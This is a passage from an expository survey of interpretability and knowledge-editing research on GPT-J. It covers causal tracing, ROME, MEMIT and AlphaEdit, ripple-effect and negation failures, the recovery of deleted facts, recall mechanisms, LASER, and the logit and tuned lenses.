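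Hase and colleagues then used regression to measure how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explains. The choice of layer for the ROME edit explained 94.7% alone, the tracing effect explained 1.6% alone, and the two together explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points once the layer was known.

That last figure slightly overstates the result. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Nearly all the variance is therefore between the last layer and the rest, which left almost none for tracing to explain. Reworded prompts are a better test, because there the choice of layer explains only 27.9% of the variance. Adding the tracing effect raises this to 30.3%, a bigger gain, but about 70% remains unexplained and the conclusion still holds.

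The result also held with a different model (GPT-2 XL), a different dataset (zsRE) and a different localisation method (setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them). It might still have arisen because GPT-J spreads each fact across so many layers that an edit at any of them changes part of it. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added 0.2 points.

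### Changing the task to suit the tracing

Inserting a falsehood may be the wrong test, because the location of an old fact might not matter for overriding it, even though it should matter for erasing it. Hase and colleagues devised four more tasks that are closer to what causal tracing does. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance from tracing across four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or of five.

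| Task | What the edit should do | Largest gain from tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make GPT-J answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely although noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

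Fact forcing has no practical use, but it has the same input and goal as causal tracing. It showed the clearest positive relationship of any task, but only when the researchers edited by fine-tuning. Even then, the choice of layer mattered far more, and it alone explained 63.4% of the variance in the case with the 3.2-point gain.

The erasure result is probably the most important for safety, because someone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model would like to know where it is stored, and tracing gave almost no help with that.

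### What remains of localisation

The experiments refute the idea that tracing a fact tells you which layer to edit. They also weaken a common argument in interpretability, in which researchers alter a component they claim holds some information and treat the expected change in behaviour as confirmation. ROME can rewrite a fact by editing almost any layer of GPT-J, so a successful edit at layer 6 cannot show that the fact was stored there.

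Hase and colleagues hypothesize that an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact because information builds up gradually across layers, so a large enough change in one layer may override what five or ten others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream.

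There is a reasonable defence of causal tracing, and Hase and colleagues make most of it in their own paper. Tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average at that token than at others. Tracing also measures where information is present in the activations during one run, not where a change to the weights would be most effective, so its maps can be correct without being a guide to editing. This defence seems right, but it concedes a good deal, because it separates the "locating and editing" that the ROME paper's title put together.

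The evidence comes from short English sentences about simple relations, tested on models no larger than GPT-J. Hase and colleagues still think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point.

Like ROME, the study required access to change the model's activations and weights. It ran on one 48 GB graphics card, with about eight hours of editing per method and twelve hours of tracing. Hase did the work as a student researcher at Google, which had far larger models of its own. Using GPT-J let him and his colleagues test Meng and colleagues' claim on a model that Meng's group had also used, and publish code that others could run.

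### Whether other beliefs follow

Suppose ROME has edited GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and someone asks the model, "What is the official language of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" Answering takes three steps, from the tower to its city, from the city to its country, and from the country to its official language.

1. The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. (The edit changed this.)
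2. Rome is in Italy.
3. The official language of Italy is Italian.

The model already had the second and third facts, so a person who believed the first as well would answer "Italian". Before the edit, the chain ran through Paris and France to "French". Nothing in ROME's procedure makes the new chain work, because its search for the new value rewards the model for predicting "Rome" after sentences about the tower's location, but not for predicting "Italian" or "Italy".

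In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of questions whose answers depend on edited facts, and used it to test editing methods on GPT-J and other models. The edited models recalled the new facts well when asked directly but failed on most of these questions. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) looked at a wider range of consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For example, if an edit gives someone a new father, it should usually give them new siblings too. They tested about 5,000 edits on several models, including GPT-J, and none of the methods that rewrite weights changed the related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best.

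Newer methods have not closed the gap. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) used a corrected version of MQuAKE to test Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 after applying all the edits in sequence. AlphaEdit, one of the strongest recent methods, scored 91% on the edited facts when the evaluation fed the model the correct preceding tokens of each answer, but 60% when the model had to write the answer unaided. It scored 7.9% on multi-hop questions, compared with 18.4% for the paper's own method, GLIME. GLIME also trains the model to keep preferring good answers when it receives unrelated requests, which is meant to prevent overfitting to the edited sentences.

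The advantage of the prompt has lasted too. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, store new facts in an external memory. Their system, LightEdit, looks up facts that may bear on a question, uses a small trained classifier to discard irrelevant ones, and adds the rest to the prompt. It then lowers the probability of the first token of the old answer. They tested Llama 3 on Cohen and colleagues' data after 1,000 edits:

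| Method | Edited facts | Carry-over to other wordings and contexts | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AlphaEdit | 98% | 48% | 29% |
| LightEdit | 98% | 96% | 99.8% |

LightEdit has an advantage here because its classifier was trained on 1,000 examples. Still, it only needs to read and adjust next-token probabilities. If the aim is to have a model give up-to-date answers, rather than to understand how it stores old ones, much of the work may not require changing weights.

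Inserting the word "not" is a simpler test than multi-hop reasoning. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) call the field's success illusory. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, which makes a tiny change to an input that preserves its meaning but forces a wrong output. Both search for the easiest way to push a model towards a chosen output, which may be a shortcut. For example, an edit might only link the name "Danielle Darrieux" to the word "English", regardless of the words between them.

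They tried nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but not on GPT-J. After an edit that made English the French actress's mother tongue, they asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also did the reverse, editing with the negated sentence and testing with the plain one. For MEMIT on Llama 3, with data derived from COUNTERFACT, the model produced the edited word in

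- 98.2% of cases when both the edit and the test were positive,
- 69.4% when only the test was negated,
- 81.5% when only the edit was negated.

In the last two cases, the right score is close to zero. Liu and colleagues also prompted Qwen2.5 to classify the new statement as true or false. After MEMIT, the model produced the new answer in 93.4% of cases but correctly classified the statement as true in only 37.3%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

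"Illusory" is too strong a word to describe all of these results, though. On WCF, another of their datasets, Llama 3 edited with MEMIT gave the edited word in 77.5% of positive tests and only 6.2% of negated ones, which is close to the desired result. Language models also handle negation poorly without any editing, so editing may not be responsible for all of the failure. This is a less convincing explanation for the tests where only the edit was negated. On WCF, too, editing with "is not" made the model assert what the edit denied in 43.6% of cases.

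### Deleted facts that come back

An edit replaces a fact if it makes the model more likely to give a new answer than the old one. Deleting a home address or a dangerous instruction requires more, because nobody must be able to recover the old answer, even by trying to extract it.

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME and other editing methods to delete facts from GPT-J, then tried to extract those facts from the edited model. They succeeded 38% of the time. They counted an attempt as a success if the deleted answer was among a limited number of candidates, which is sensible for private information because someone looking for a phone number can try several. They also developed defences that helped against some attacks, but found none that worked against all of them.

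An edit can therefore stop GPT-J from giving an answer without removing the information. This matters particularly for open weights, because a developer who publishes them can't block or monitor extraction attempts, as a company serving a model through an API can, and has to rely on the deletion itself.

### Edits that keep arriving

Facts change continually, so a useful editing method has to keep working over thousands of successive edits, but ROME and MEMIT do not. Each batch of MEMIT edits shifts the old facts a little, and these shifts add up over many batches.

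Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy in *AlphaEdit*: allow only those changes that leave the old facts exactly where they are. As before, let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of the knowledge to preserve. A change $\Delta$ to the matrix $W$ has no effect on them if $\Delta K_0 = 0$. To guarantee this, AlphaEdit finds the directions that the old keys do not use, which are the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$ with eigenvalues of practically zero. With these vectors as the columns of $U_0$, the matrix

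$$P = U_0U_0^T$$

projects any vector onto the unused directions, known as the null space. Since $PK_0 = 0$, every change of the form $\Delta P$ satisfies

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

AlphaEdit then looks for the best change of this form. With $K_1$ and $V_1$ for the new keys and values, and $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits, it minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta P\|^2.$$

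The first term writes the new facts, the second discourages changes to earlier edits, and the third keeps the change small. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the solution, with $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the gap between wanted and current values:

$$\Delta P = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Take the small example used for ROME, where $W$ is the 2×2 identity matrix and the key $(1,1)$ should return $(3,1)$. Suppose that the only old key is $(1,0)$. The unused direction is then $(0,1)$, and $P$ has 0 and 1 on its diagonal. With no earlier edits and a negligible $\lambda$, the formula gives

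$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new key returns $(3,1)$, and the old key $(1,0)$ still returns exactly $(1,0)$. ROME had changed the old key's output to $(2,0)$, or to $(1.4,0)$ when the old keys used that coordinate more heavily.

The guarantee covers only the sample of old knowledge that went into $K_0$. Earlier edits are protected less firmly than the original facts, because the second term penalizes changes to them but doesn't rule them out. The unused directions can also run out. A key in GPT-J has 16,384 coordinates, so there are at most 16,384 independent directions, and the old knowledge occupies some of them.

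Suresh and Hariharan, who list themselves as independent researchers, reran the published code in June 2026. On GPT-J, after 2,000 COUNTERFACT edits in batches of 100, they measured 99.8% efficacy, 96.1% generalisation and 75.7% specificity, all within half a percentage point of the original figures. They then continued to 10,000 edits, compared with 3,000 in the original study. The table gives efficacy first and specificity second, in per cent.

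| Model | No edits | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |

After 5,000 edits, all four models perform at chance level, as GPT-J did after 10,000 edits with ROME. GPT-J then recovers almost completely. Suresh and Hariharan describe it as the most robust of the four and suggest that its weights may suit AlphaEdit's geometry, but they leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

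There is good reason to suspect that the collapse at 5,000 edits is an artefact. Another 5,000 edits seem unlikely to repair a model that could no longer tell two words apart, and GPT-J's performance on general language tasks declined only gradually over the same range. The generated text is another reason for doubt, because the edited models wrote incoherently and the researchers traced part of the problem to a flaw in the published code for generating text. They could not establish whether the editing caused the rest.

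GPT-J's robustness on those general tasks is also less impressive because it began with low scores on some of them. Llama 3 8B started higher, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that only sound unsafe, held steady for about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. So a long series of factual corrections may also weaken a model's safety training.

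### GPT-J in the newest editing research

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results for AlphaEdit on GPT-J in *More Edits, More Stable*. They made 20,000 edits from zsRE and about 17,000 from WikiBigEdit, again 100 at a time. Their own method is StableEdit. The scores are percentages.

| GPT-J | zsRE efficacy | zsRE generalisation | zsRE specificity | WikiBigEdit efficacy | WikiBigEdit generalisation | WikiBigEdit specificity |
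|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27.2 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 30.0 | 29.1 | 32.6 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 50.2 | 43.3 | 12.5 | 69.7 | 55.0 | 21.2 |
| StableEdit | 82.1 | 78.4 | 31.5 | 75.1 | 68.1 | 44.0 |

MEMIT raised GPT-J's accuracy on zsRE to 97% when it made 10,000 edits in one batch, but making 20,000 edits in 200 successive batches destroyed the model. AlphaEdit did better, but GPT-J still lost more than half its accuracy on unrelated zsRE questions. AlphaEdit's efficacy on zsRE was 86.1% on Llama 3 and 50.2% on GPT-J, while on WikiBigEdit it was slightly higher on GPT-J.

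StableEdit protects old facts by a different route. For each edit it computes the gradient $v$, which shows how the MLP's output should move to make the new answer more likely. If thousands of edits all push partly in the same direction, their common part accumulates and carries the model away from its original state. StableEdit therefore keeps a running mean $m$ and spread $\sigma$ of all gradients so far. In the simplest form of the method, each coordinate becomes

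$$\tilde v = \frac{v - m}{\sigma}.$$

Subtracting the mean removes the common part, and dividing by the spread keeps any one coordinate from dominating. StableEdit itself also corrects for correlations between coordinates. A regression with a penalty on large changes then turns the results into a weight update. On GPT-J, Ma and colleagues found that successive updates were almost at right angles to each other, so they interfered little. Without the normalisation, the updates were no longer close to right angles.

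With this method, early edits help later ones because they improve the estimates of $m$ and $\sigma$. StableEdit therefore makes a few practice edits first. Ma and colleagues also prove that the updates stay bounded and that unrelated edits interfere less and less. But the proof assumes that the distribution of gradients drifts more and more slowly, an assumption they could check only indirectly.

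The largest test made 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits to GPT-J, with an efficacy of 71.5% and a specificity of 52.8%, well above the unedited model's specificity of 32.6%. Editing at this scale looks more like further training than like changing single facts. Merely preserving unrelated knowledge could not raise specificity, so the edits probably also taught GPT-J something general, perhaps the format of the questions.

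GPT-J was five years old when these studies appeared. It probably remains in use because researchers can compare new methods with ROME and MEMIT, and because it fits on one graphics card. LightEdit's developers repeated their Llama 3 experiments on it. But it is no longer a standard choice, as neither Liu and colleagues nor GLIME's developers used it.

Editing methods developed on GPT-J may depend on its design. When Suresh and Hariharan tried AlphaEdit on newer models, it reached 99.8% efficacy on Qwen2.5 3B but only 45.3% on Google's Gemma 2 and 48.9% on Microsoft's Phi-3. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP before adding it to the residual stream, a step that GPT-J lacks. AlphaEdit assumes that an edit's change to the MLP's output reaches the stream unchanged, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the method fails on Gemma 2 because the rescaling violates this assumption. Phi-3 merges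 several matrices that other models keep separate, and they think the method may be taking the subject's key from the wrong place.

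## How GPT-J retrieves a fact

A successful edit reveals little about how GPT-J finds a fact. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces what happens between the prompt and the answer. In one example, the model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The subject is "Beats Music", the remaining words express the relation, and the model makes its prediction at the last token, "by".

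They propose three steps:

1. MLPs in the early layers fill the residual stream at the last subject token, "Music", with information about the company.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last token, "by".
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick "Apple" out of everything stored at "Music" and copy it to "by".

The evidence comes from COUNTERFACT prompts that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. Most of the detailed figures are for GPT-2 XL, with GPT-J's in the appendices.

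### Cutting the connections between tokens

A researcher can use attention knockout to find out when the subject's information reaches "by". This means stopping the attention heads from carrying the information there at different depths and seeing when the answer gets worse. Setting a head's score for one position (the match between query and key) to minus infinity reduces that position's share of attention to zero, so the head copies nothing from there. If three positions have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

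In their knockout experiments, Geva and colleagues blocked all the attention heads in five neighbouring layers of GPT-J at a time, or nine in GPT-2 XL, because information blocked in only one layer might get through in the next. Knockout shows where information moves, so it complements causal tracing, which shows where information is present.

Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60% in both models. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject, even in sentences that mention the subject first.

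Part of the drop occurs because GPT-style models perform worse when they can't attend to the first token of a text, whatever that token is, and in many prompts it belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token readable, blocking the subject caused a drop of at most 40% instead of 60%. Blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J caused a drop of less than 5% instead of about 20%. The two peaks were smaller but stayed in the same order.

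### From "Music" to "Apple"

To see what the subject's vector contains, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to it after each layer, as in the logit lens, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. At layer 22 of GPT-J, the tokens for the American football player Joe Montana included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". They counted how many of the 50 also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. The average of the subject's input token vectors gave only 11.5%, so the layers add most of the information.

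This measure is loose, since each subject had about 1,070 acceptable tokens and a vague word such as "career" could count as knowledge of Joe Montana. The difference between positions is more convincing than the share itself, because the share was much lower at every other position checked.

Next they set the outputs of either the MLPs or the attention heads to zero at the last subject token, for ten layers in a row. In GPT-2 XL, removing the early MLPs cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, and removing attention cut it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed the same pattern. But ten layers make up more than a third of GPT-J, so the experiment gives little evidence about which early layers are responsible.

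For the third step, Geva and colleagues looked at what each attention layer adds to the residual stream at the last token. They read this addition through the unembedding and counted an extraction if the top token was the model's final answer. The table gives the percentage of prompts with an extraction in at least one layer.

| Condition | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2 | 76.7 |
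| Attention, subject blocked | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Attention, everything except the subject blocked | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| Attention, only the last subject token and the last token readable | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| MLPs, nothing blocked | 31.3 | 41.0 |

Attention does more of the extracting than the MLPs in both models, and this extraction depends on the subject. Geva and colleagues also conclude from the GPT-2 XL figures that the critical information is at just two positions, the last subject token and the last token of the prompt. GPT-J's figures support this less well. GPT-J extracted the answer more often when it could read only the whole subject (45.6%) than when it could read only those two positions (34.8%). It may draw on several of the subject's tokens, or this may be the first-token effect again.

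The heads make the answer stand out as they extract it. At the moment of extraction, the answer, such as "Apple", ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens in the subject's vector, and attention moved it to first place. Some heads store the link between subject and answer in their weights. For fixed shares of attention, a head multiplies the vectors it reads by a constant matrix, and Geva and colleagues worked out which output tokens that matrix favours for each input token. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL links "iPod" with "Apple". In GPT-J, they found a head that linked the subject and answer this way for 39.3% of the extractions. These results suggest that the heads' weights also store some facts, whereas ROME and MEMIT treat the MLPs as the store.

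Knockout changes activations, which is the fourth level of access, and analyzing the heads requires the weights. Most of the team worked at Google, so this is another case of researchers at a large company choosing EleutherAI's model for published work.

### Relations as linear maps

Geva and colleagues located the extraction but did not describe it as a formula. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked whether one simple formula could replace it for all the subjects of a relation. Let $s$ be the vector at the last subject token after some middle layer, and $o$ the vector from which the model finally reads its prediction. For a fixed relation, everything in between is a complicated function, $o = F(s)$. Near a known subject $s_0$, calculus offers a straight-line approximation:

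$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0) = Ws + b,$$

$$\text{with}\quad W = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s_0} \quad\text{and}\quad b = F(s_0) - Ws_0.$$

If $s$ were a single number and $F$ had a value of 5 and a slope of 3 at $s = 2$, then $W$ would be 3, $b$ would be −1, and the formula would predict 5.3 for $s = 2.1$. For GPT-J, $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 table of slopes. Any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point, so the formula is interesting only if the same $W$ and $b$ also work for subjects far from $s_0$.

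Hernandez and colleagues averaged $W$ and $b$ over eight examples per relation, the most that fitted on one 48 GB graphics card. The slopes came out too shallow, so they multiplied $W$ by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J. This raised the average agreement with the model from 43% to 59%. They ran two tests:

- Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which $Ws + b$ leads to the same top token as the full model.
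- Causality tests whether the formula can steer the model. To turn Miles Davis from a trumpeter into a guitarist, they take $o'$ from a guitarist, compute $\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$, and put $s + \Delta s$ in place of $s$. The score is the share of attempts after which the model predicts the new answer. (They invert only the strongest components of $W$, because the weak ones would swamp the result.)

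The tests covered 47 relations and used only examples that the model answered correctly. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for 48% of the relations. A selection shows how uneven the results were:

| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
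| Athlete to sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Musician to instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Product to company | 30 | 31% | 54% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The overall share of 48% overstates how well the method accounts for factual recall. Six of the 22 relations above the 60% threshold have only two or three possible answers, which makes agreement by chance likely. Several others are grammatical. Of the 26 relations that Hernandez and colleagues class as factual, only seven passed the threshold. The score for one of these seven, a person's university, is inflated because the scoring checks only the first token and so treats any two answers that begin with "University of" as a match.

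GPT-J can name the chief executives of dozens of companies, so it must retrieve them in a way that the formula doesn't capture. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that some relations have too many possible answers for a single layer to encode linearly. That explanation fits fathers and chief executives, but the past-tense relation has 76 possible answers and the formula predicts them almost perfectly. An answer that closely resembles its subject, as "walked" resembles "walk", may be easier to compute.

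The causality scores are higher, averaging 81%. For each relation, the researchers chose the layer that gave the best causality, which favours this score. A linear map can also give the right direction for an edit without reproducing the model's own answers.

They also used the formula to test whether GPT-J still encoded a fact that its output contradicted. They stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital of England is Oslo, and had the model complete the sentence a third time. On 11,891 such prompts, GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's formula to the vector at "England", the true answer came first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%. False context can therefore change GPT-J's output even when the true answer can still be read from the subject's vector.

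Taking derivatives and replacing vectors require the fourth level of access. The researchers worked at universities, with an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy.

Later work suggests that some of the failures came from the method. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fitted linear maps to predict the answer's row in the unembedding matrix, using many more examples per relation, instead of deriving the maps from the model's slopes. In three newer models, the right answer then ranked high even for relations about people and companies. The average reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the answer always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second, was 0.69 for people and 0.58 for companies. The maps worked best about three quarters of the way through the layers. A fitted map shows that the answer is present in linear form, but not that the model uses the map to retrieve it. Fitting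 the maps requires only the third level of access to the model's activations and its unembedding matrix.

### Better answers from trimmed matrices

If late layers only had to pass on an answer that attention had extracted, removing most of a late MLP matrix should do little good. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found that it nearly doubled GPT-J's accuracy on one test of facts. Their method is called LASER, for layer-selective rank reduction. It relies on the fact that any matrix is a sum of simple parts,

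$$W = \sigma_1 u_1v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2v_2^T + \dots,$$

where the $u_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors of length one and the strengths $\sigma_i$ run from largest to smallest. LASER keeps the first few parts and deletes the rest. It involves no further training, only a search for the best matrix, layer and number of parts.

A small example shows how deleting weak parts can change an answer. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

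and suppose that the first output supports "French" and the second supports "the". The input $(1,5)$ gives $(4,5)$, so "the" wins. Without the weaker part, the output is $(4,0)$ and "French" wins.

Reducing the first of the two MLP matrices in GPT-J's last layer to 1% of its maximum rank raised the model's accuracy on COUNTERFACT's true facts from 13.1% to 24.0%. This was the best single reduction, and reducing matrices in several layers raised accuracy to 29.2%. Reducing the rank of MLP matrices hurt performance in early layers and began to help only around layer 20, while reducing the rank of attention matrices made little difference. Results on other tasks varied. Each result is for the best setting found on a fifth of the data, tested on the rest.

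| Test | GPT-J | GPT-J with LASER |
|---|---|---|
| COUNTERFACT | 13.1% | 24.0% |
| Wikidata questions | 51.8% | 65.9% |
| FEVER (is a claim true?) | 50.2% | 56.2% |
| Gender of a person in a short biography | 70.9% | 97.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 54.9% | 55.6% |
| HotPotQA (harder questions, longer answers) | 19.6% | 19.5% |

The cut to the first MLP matrix slightly reduced the model's general ability. Its perplexity on the Pile, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 4.8 to 5.0.

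Sharma and colleagues believe that the weak parts of the matrix contain noise that hides facts the model has learned only faintly. To test this, they searched the Pile for texts that mention both the subject and the answer of each COUNTERFACT fact, and found that the corrected answers were mostly about facts that rarely appear there. When they also ran the model with only the weak parts of the matrix, it predicted either common words such as "the" and "of" or wrong answers of the right type.

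Part of the gain has a simpler explanation. Before the cut, GPT-J mostly answered these questions with a common word, and on COUNTERFACT the researchers let it produce only one token. It would have failed even if it was about to write "the" followed by the right name. Llama 2 could write up to ten tokens on the same test, and LASER raised its accuracy only from 35.6% to 37.6%. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) explains LASER similarly: MLPs learn which generic words tend to follow a word such as "in", and trimming them allows the model to give the specific answer. But this explanation can't account for all of the gain, because GPT-J could also write ten tokens on the Wikidata questions and still gained 14 points. The recovery of stored facts can't explain the largest gain, on gender, because the biography is in the prompt.

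LASER requires the fifth level of access because it changes the model's weights. The search for rare facts required the sixth level, access to the training data. Sharma and colleagues say they chose GPT-J for their main analysis largely because its training data was public. The work took place during an internship at Microsoft Research.

### How the accounts fit together, and newer models

All three studies suggest that GPT-J needs its early layers to retrieve a fact. Geva and colleagues found that removing early MLPs destroyed most of the information about the subject, and trimming those same MLPs made GPT-J worse in the LASER experiments. Hernandez and colleagues' formula also failed when they applied it to the subject's token vectors before any layer had processed them. The linear maps they found are also consistent with extraction by attention, because a head whose attention shares are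 fixed is a linear map, apart from normalisation.

Less is known about what happens later in the model. In nearly a quarter of GPT-J's correct answers, no attention layer ranked the answer first. The MLPs sometimes promote the right answer and sometimes obscure it, and Sharma and colleagues do not know why noise builds up in the late MLPs. All the factual tests used short prompts, mostly with one-word answers.

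*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this account holds outside GPT-style models by repeating causal tracing and related tests on 17 models. GPT and Llama models followed the older pattern, with the strongest effects in early MLPs. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention mattered more. One test conflicted with this result, because holding attention at its corrupted values barely reduced the effect in the Qwen-based models. Choe and colleagues attribute this to the test not suppressing attention enough, and report that setting the outputs to zero confirmed the role of attention. The four models they present in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the two that break the pattern are both Qwen-based, so the exception may not reflect a general difference between architectures.

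In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined the first step, enriching the subject, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process her name for the model to answer "German". They skipped as many of the other layers as they could, feeding the skipped layers vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. In the example they illustrate, layers 4 and 8 were enough. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and the last necessary layer was in the early to middle part of the model. These results agree with the GPT-J work on where enrichment ends, but not with the idea that a continuous block of layers steadily adds information.

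For most facts, Hochman and colleagues also found at least one alternative route, longer and deeper than the one the model normally uses. They suggest that an edit succeeds because it changes a step the computation needs, even if the fact isn't stored there. This would help explain why tracing was a poor guide to editing GPT-J, although they did not test GPT-J. Alternative routes could also make deletion harder, since removing a fact from one set of layers may leave another way to reach it. Their study, like the one by Choe and colleagues, requires changing activations, the fourth level of access.

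## Reading predictions and truth from the middle layers

The logit lens decodes a middle layer as if it were the last. A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 forum post about GPT-2, and Geva and colleagues used it to read what GPT-J had stored about Joe Montana. If a middle layer holds a better answer than the model's final one, reading the activations can reveal information that is missing from the output.

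### Decoding a layer early

After layer $l$, the residual stream $x_l$ still lacks the attention and MLP outputs, $a_j$ and $m_j$, of every later layer $j$. With LN for the final normalisation and $U$ for the unembedding matrix, the model's logits are

$$U\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(x_l + \sum_{j>l}(a_j + m_j)\Big),$$

and the logit lens simply leaves out the sum:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x_l) = U\,\mathrm{LN}(x_l).$$

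On GPT-2, the readings moved fairly steadily towards the final prediction, as though the model formed a rough prediction early and refined it layer by layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) set out to explain why several other models gave much poorer readings. On GPT-Neo, the model family EleutherAI released before GPT-J, nostalgebraist had found little of use, and keeping the last layer in the calculation only partly helped. On the multilingual model BLOOM and a small version of Meta's OPT, the top-scoring token in more than half of the layers was often the current input token rather than a plausible next one.

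Leaving out the sum treats the later layers' contribution as zero, but its average may be far from zero, and the model may depend on it as a constant. Layers also represent the same information in different ways, so a matrix that fits the last layer can give wrong results on an earlier one. A few very large coordinates make this worse. In Pythia 12B, one of EleutherAI's later models, two such coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation in the residual stream from then on.

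Even when the logit lens produces sensible tokens, it is systematically biased towards some words. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's average final probabilities. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 12B and Pythia 160M differ by only 0.0068 bits. This bias makes it misleading to describe the logit lens readings as a belief that the model updates on evidence, because an observer who knew the bias could predict which way the belief would move, and changes in a rational belief should not be predictable in that way.

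### A translator for each layer

The tuned lens corrects these faults with a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l x_l + b_l).$$

The vector makes up for what the later layers add on average. The matrix converts the layer's way of representing information into the one the unembedding expects. (A matrix followed by a constant shift is an affine map.)

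Suppose that the vocabulary has two words and that the final layer uses its first coordinate for "mat" and its second for "the". Layer 10 happens to use them the other way round. If it holds $(1,3)$, it favours "mat", but the logit lens reads "the". With

$$A_{10} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad b_{10} = 0,$$

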